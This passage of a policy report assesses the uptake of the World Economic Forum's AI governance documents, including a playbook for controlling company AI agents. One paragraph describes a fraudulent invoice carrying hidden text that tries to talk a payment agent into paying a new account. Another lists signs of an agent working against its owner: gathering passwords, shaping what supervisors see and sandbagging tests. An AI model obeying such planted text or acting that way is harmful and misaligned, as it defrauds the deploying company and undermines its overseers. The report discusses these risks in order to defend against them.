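The company fills in the profile in three phases. It designs the agent and its limits, then builds the controls and tests them without real money, and finally monitors the agent at work. The right people must approve each phase before the company can move to the next.

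Section D is the most valuable part. Under the playbook, every limit in section C must have a technical control, and no critical limit should depend solely on another AI system. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a new account number and hidden text telling the agent that the account has already been checked. If the ban on changing bank details were only an instruction to the agent, the hidden text might override it. But the agent's login can't change the account, so the fraudster gets no money.

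A dishonest supplier could still get around the controls by splitting a €9,000 bill for goods it never fully delivered into five bills of €1,800, each below the limit. The company should therefore also cap what the agent can pay one supplier in a week.

The limit also determines how much checking people have to do. If 400 invoices a month need approval, that is about 20 per working day, or an hour's work at three minutes each. If a much lower limit means 1,600 need approval, checking them takes four hours a day, and the reviewer may start approving everything. The playbook warns about this kind of fatigue and recommends saving human checks for the actions that matter most.

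The playbook contains no completed ACAP and few figures, so the company has to choose its own limits and tests. This is fairly easy for invoices, because finance departments have long used spending limits and split duties between staff. It would be harder for an agent that answers customer complaints, because a careless promise can be expensive and no payment system will block it.

An ACAP also starts as a document, and the company has to turn it into working software. The playbook expresses the hope that future versions will be machine-readable. Engineers are already working on that problem separately. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft technical specification from three months before the ACAP, describes access tokens that specify which actions an agent may take and for which task. In both schemes, an agent can give another agent only the powers it already has itself. There is no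 established link between the two schemes.

### From public buyers to companies

The alliance published seven reports in the first half of 2026. Only the report on the ACAP was mainly about controlling AI systems, and none was about public purchasing. The others covered subjects such as how companies can get more out of AI and where countries should invest.

The Forum's guidance still addresses governments. The 2025 playbook tells them to fund research, clarify the law and consider favouring AI developers with good safeguards when they buy AI. But purchasing is now only one of many incentives it lists, and for buying AI it recommends a risk framework by other authors rather than the Forum's own toolkit.

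The change is reasonable because companies are deploying agents quickly, and a furniture maker needs different advice from a council buying a benefits system. The ACAP is also more precise than the procurement guidelines about who must approve what, and on what evidence.

But the shift from governments to companies has drawbacks. A government's mistakes can hurt people who depend on a public benefit more than a company's mistakes hurt most customers, because those people can't go elsewhere. Outsiders could also read the São Paulo metro's risk assessment, whereas a company can complete an ACAP without publishing it or acting on it.

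### Has anyone taken the documents up?

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the Presidio framework, the 2025 playbook or the ACAP. The Forum's reports on them don't name a company that has applied them, a government that has put them into its rules or a standards body that has adopted them. The procurement guidelines, by contrast, had named pilots from the start.

The alliance's work has received plenty of endorsements. The United Arab Emirates praised the alliance when it published its first papers, in a statement carried by the World Economic Forum (2024). Members of the working group behind the 2025 playbook praised it in the World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025), but their praise doesn't show that their own companies follow the advice. The IT company NTT Data has a copy of the playbook on its website, which shows only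 that the document is circulating.

The ACAP has been public for just over six months, so some companies may be using it privately. The Presidio framework has been public for almost three years. Many companies now test models and publish documentation about them, but several did so before the framework came out, and the framework describes these safeguards as already widely used.

### The risks of the most capable models

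The documents pay some attention to severe risks. The Presidio framework mentions that people could misuse models to create harmful biological compounds, and that this may become more likely as models become more open. The ACAP playbook lists warning signs that an agent may be working against its owner, such as collecting passwords, influencing what its supervisors see, or deliberately doing badly on tests. It tells companies to contain and investigate such an agent immediately.

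That is good advice for the furniture maker, which can cut off the agent's access to the bank but can't retrain the model or easily find out why it behaved that way. The World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*, the page for the alliance's work on the most advanced AI, lists only one publication, the ACAP playbook. It is for organisations that deploy agents, not for the laboratories that build the models.

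The laboratories' own safety frameworks deal with this more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that identifies dangerous capabilities, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon, and links them to stronger safeguards. These policies are also largely voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them, but they give outsiders something specific to check.

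The law has also moved ahead of the Forum. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

The Forum came closest to this in 2023, when the Presidio Recommendations called for independent reviews and raised the possibility of licensing. The later framework includes outside audits but doesn't specify what result should stop a release. For example, it has no rule for deciding whether a laboratory should release a new model that could help make a biological weapon.

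## How the projects' influence compares, and who wrote them

There is no good evidence that any of the Forum's AI projects changed a result, and only one has decent evidence that it changed a decision. The table shows the highest level of influence each project has reached and the best evidence for it. It also shows whether a public body was among the main authors and whether users could attach the document to a procedure they already had to follow, which are two possible explanations for the differences.

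| Project | Highest level | Strongest evidence | Public body among main authors | Existing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement toolkit, São Paulo metro | Changed decision | The metro published an AI impact assessment with its tender | Yes, for the Brazilian material | Yes, compulsory risk documents |
| Procurement toolkit, United Kingdom | Adoption | The government issued its own version and still recommended it in 2025 | Yes | Partly, through existing legal duties |
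| Procurement toolkit, Hospital das Clínicas | Adoption | The hospital used three guidelines while reorganising its data | Yes, for the Brazilian material | No |
| Procurement toolkit, Bahrain, the UAE and India | Output | Workshops, but no documented purchase that followed the guidelines | No, but some officials contributed | No |
| Facial recognition at airports | Adoption | Narita published its completed questionnaire | No, but French legislators took part | No |
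| Facial recognition by police | Adoption | Six police forces took part in a trial | Yes, the Dutch police | No |
| Health chatbots | Adoption | A Rwandan trial applied three of the ten principles | No | No |
| Board toolkit | Adoption (weak) | The Australian directors' institute that helped to write it recommended it | No | No |
| Executives' toolkit, company buying guidelines and value alignment paper | Output | The documents exist | No | No |
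| AI Governance Alliance documents | Output | Endorsements, but no named user | No | No |

The Chief Values Officer isn't in the table because IEEE published that proposal, not the Forum.

Narita, Babyl and the police forces are placed generously, because they used the documents in trials and there is no evidence that they kept using them. The British food agency and business department may belong one level higher, but the only account of their purchases comes from the World Economic Forum and its partners.

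Even when guidelines change a decision, the results may not change. The Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept* describes a tool that ranks food businesses so that councils can inspect the riskiest first. The agency decided not to use it. The tool has no established link to the Forum's pilot, but a system bought in line with every guideline could also go unused.

The Forum estimates results for some of its other work. Its *Our Impact 2024-2025* (2025) credits a project on customs and trade with helping to save traders over $213 million. The Forum could have tried to make a similar estimate for the metro's delays.

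### What goes with deeper adoption

Having a government official among the lead authors seems to help adoption. Britain lent the project an official who became one of the five lead authors, and it then adopted the guidelines more fully than anyone else. But a government that lends an official for a year probably already intends to use the result, so the loan may have reflected Britain's interest more than it caused adoption. A smaller contribution is clearly not enough to ensure adoption. Eight people from public bodies in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates helped with the guidelines, only two fewer than from Britain, but neither country has a documented purchase that followed them.

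Documented adoption involves a named user almost by definition, but naming a user in advance often doesn't lead to anything. For example, the 2020 guidelines also announced a pilot in Colombia, which is missing from the list of pilots in the World Economic Forum's 2022 review.

The most promising explanation is that the assessment fit into an existing procedure. The metro's staff already had to prepare risk documents, so they could add the assessment without waiting for a new rule. This is only one case, but there are similar ones elsewhere. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of stem cell research, where top journals accept papers only from researchers who follow agreed standards. The American city that turned down a secretive vendor had similar power, because its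 AI review took place before any purchase.

Later legal duties don't seem to make organisations adopt the Forum's documents more fully. Police forces in the EU have to follow the AI Act whether or not they know of the Forum's framework, and Britain's Procurement Act left parts of the 2020 guidelines out of date.

Companies also seem to look to the law itself. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, and people checked at least a tenth of the sample. Only 13% of the companies named an AI governance framework that they followed. Of those, 53% named the EU AI Act, though citing a law does not prove compliance with it. Nearly half of the companies that named the Act operate outside the EU. Among all the companies that named a framework, 12% named NIST's, 10% named an ISO/IEC standard,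 and about 44% named something outside the researchers' standard list, a category that could include Forum guidance.

There are too few projects to separate these explanations properly, especially as some of the same people worked on several of them.

### Why similar advice proves little

Much of the Forum's advice was already available elsewhere. In 2019 alone, Canada issued its directive on automated decisions, the OECD adopted its AI principles, an EU expert group published ethics guidelines, and IEEE finished its recommendations. A council that asked a supplier about bias in 2021 could have got the idea from any of these or from news coverage.

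There were also hundreds of less famous documents. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez found 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. In The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022), Gutierrez also studied the advice such programmes give on buying AI.

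The toolkit drew on earlier work. In its guidelines, the World Economic Forum reprints Canada's risk levels and cites the OECD, the EU group and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. People also carried ideas between projects. Ashley Casovan, who contributed to the toolkit as head of the non-profit AI Global, had previously worked on Canada's directive as a federal official. A later document that resembles the toolkit may therefore have taken its ideas from one of the toolkit's sources.

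The best evidence of influence is a record of who wrote a text and where it came from. The published British guidelines include such a record, which traces their origin to the World Economic Forum's project.

A dated citation is weaker evidence of influence, because it shows that an author knew of the document but not that it changed the author's mind. For example, the UN working group cited the Forum's guidelines but would probably have recommended human rights checks without them.

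Copied mistakes can be better evidence of influence than copied advice, because two authors are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The Forum's workbook misprints requirement 6.1 as 6.6. If a government's purchasing manual had the same misprint in the same place, its writers would almost certainly have worked from the toolkit.

To find out whether the toolkit changes decisions, researchers would need to compare buyers who had it with similar buyers who did not. Suppose 40 councils are about to buy AI. A researcher gives the workbook to 20 of them, chosen at random, and to the other 20 a year later. During that year, experts who don't know which councils had the workbook check whether each tender requires separate error rates for different groups of people. If 14 tenders from the first group do, and only 5 from the second, the workbook very probably made a difference. If the numbers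 are 11 and 9, the gap could easily be chance. No study like this of any Forum toolkit appears to have been published.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell how much the Forum influenced even the metro, because Brazil's national AI strategy had already recommended impact assessments and may be why the metro wanted one. But the strategy doesn't explain why the metro used the Brazilian centre's template, so the Forum's network still deserves some of the credit.

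### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Only about 30% of the AI soft law programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database publicly mention an enforcement or implementation mechanism. The standard is low, since even an internal committee can count. The Forum's airport framework would meet it just because its plans included a certificate.

The evidence on promises by AI developers is more detailed. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as safety testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no questions about whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed it had kept these commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the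 rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the paper's other figures.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Other scores are too high. Some companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since the companies may have planned some of these measures anyway.

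At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The frameworks that do exist are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

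*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher still, rating the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. One of its reasons is that a company that spends less on safety can undercut its rivals.

A voluntary reporting scheme from the G7 has had a somewhat better start. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that companies benefited from writing the reports, internally and in their dealings with outsiders. But the scheme is so flexible that readers struggle to compare companies' reports.

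All of these companies had signed commitments. Companies can download a Forum toolkit without signing anything, so they probably follow the toolkits less faithfully, even though much of the advice is cheaper to follow than guarding a model against theft.

### Who wrote the guidance

Voluntary guidance can matter even when few people follow it closely, because it affects which questions officials consider normal to ask. Critics therefore care who writes it.

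Harris Gleckman, a sociologist who once ran the New York office of the UN's trade and development body, has criticised the Forum's methods for at least a decade. In *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (2016), he argues that the Forum's Global Redesign Initiative, a set of proposals for reforming international cooperation, would sideline decisions between governments in favour of groups that include companies. CIVICUS's *Multistakeholderism* makes a similar criticism of the Forum's Global Future Councils, groups of 20 to 30 people who propose global policies. One of these councils produced the 2024 paper on value alignment.

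In *Rethinking MSIs*, published by the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, Gleckman suggests judging multistakeholder groups by how they handle power differences between members, whether their effect on the wider world is legitimate, how well they prevent conflicts of interest, and what they base their own claims to legitimacy on.

The procurement guidelines are weak on power and conflicts of interest. They list 47 lead authors and contributors. The table counts fellows under the employer that lent them.

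| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell technology or advice on it (Splunk 6, Deloitte 4, XLPAT 4, Salesforce 2, Google 1) | 17 |
| techUK, the British technology industry's trade association | 2 |
| Other companies (a bank and a law firm) | 2 |
| Governments and public bodies | 18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 2 |
| Non-profit groups | 1 |
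| Forum staff | 1 |

Splunk alone had six people on the list, while the only person from civil society was Casovan, whose organisation later became the Responsible AI Institute. Nobody on the list came from a trade union, a disability charity or a group that represents people who claim benefits.

The list of contributors is only a rough guide to influence. More than 200 people took part in the project, and one may have drafted whole pages while another made a single comment. The guidelines don't identify who wrote each passage, so readers can't tell whether Google's employee wrote the text boxes about Google's products. The guidelines also don't describe a rule for balancing the different groups.

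The board toolkit's list of contributors is even more corporate. The only non-business group the World Economic Forum credits on it is AI4All, an education non-profit.

This imbalance is partly due to money. A large company can pay a fellow's salary for a year, but a small charity may struggle to send someone to even one workshop, and the procurement project held its discussions in eight cities, including Dubai, Toronto and Tianjin.

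Voters also cannot remove the people in charge. The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* lists Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as a trustee for 2024–2025. Salesforce had lent the procurement project a fellow and helped launch the 2019 draft, which VentureBeat covered in *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019). There is no evidence that Benioff influenced the text, but a published conflict-of-interest rule would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

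#### How strong is the criticism?

The best reply to concerns about the industry's part in writing the guidance is that governments can reject or rewrite it. Britain published its own version, for which ministers were answerable to Parliament. However, that version left out the Forum's request that buyers describe how people could contest automated decisions. On this point, the guidance written with the industry protected the public better than the elected government's version did, which suggests that the authors' backgrounds are not enough to judge the guidance by.

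Governments with few experts benefit less from the freedom to rewrite the guidelines. Britain had a specialist office to revise them, but officials in a small town might copy them whole and not notice what is missing.

Suppliers also know which records a developer can realistically provide and which tests are expensive, so guidance written without their input could be unworkable. But a drafting team can consult suppliers without making them lead authors.

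Speed and reach are further advantages. The Forum finished the toolkit in about 18 months, and Brazil could adapt it without negotiating with anyone. Governments could write such guidance together under the one-country-one-vote system that Gleckman contrasts with the Forum's. But they would probably take much longer, and many governments are not elected either.

Gleckman's criticism is therefore strongest against documents that help settle questions voters disagree about, such as whether the police should scan faces in public, and much weaker against advice to give bidders a sample of the data.

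### Does soft law lead to binding law or delay it?

The safety frameworks of AI developers are a good example of soft law leading to legal requirements. Companies first published them voluntarily, so legislators didn't have to invent the idea or guess whether companies could carry it out. The EU's code of practice for the most powerful models then required signatories to give regulators a framework, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

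But starting with voluntary frameworks may also have weakened the law. If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less, and most of the frameworks already committed companies to little. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes a violation very hard to prove.

Gleckman, however, has argued that voluntary codes become the norm while their supporters reject binding rules, according to Common Dreams (2016). The White House commitments might be an example. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the executive order that had added some federal safety requirements, and in April 2026 the United States still had no single federal AI law, as Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO noted. Any company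 that opposes such a law can present its commitments as a substitute.

This is much weaker evidence than the Californian example. The commitments outlasted the order, but that doesn't show they delayed a law. Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law. Showing a delay would require evidence that legislators or lobbyists used the commitments as a reason to wait.

There is no sign that any of the Forum's AI documents has delayed a law. The Brazilian impact assessment probably came closest to helping with one, because Langevin could send the Senate's drafters a template that a public body had already used.
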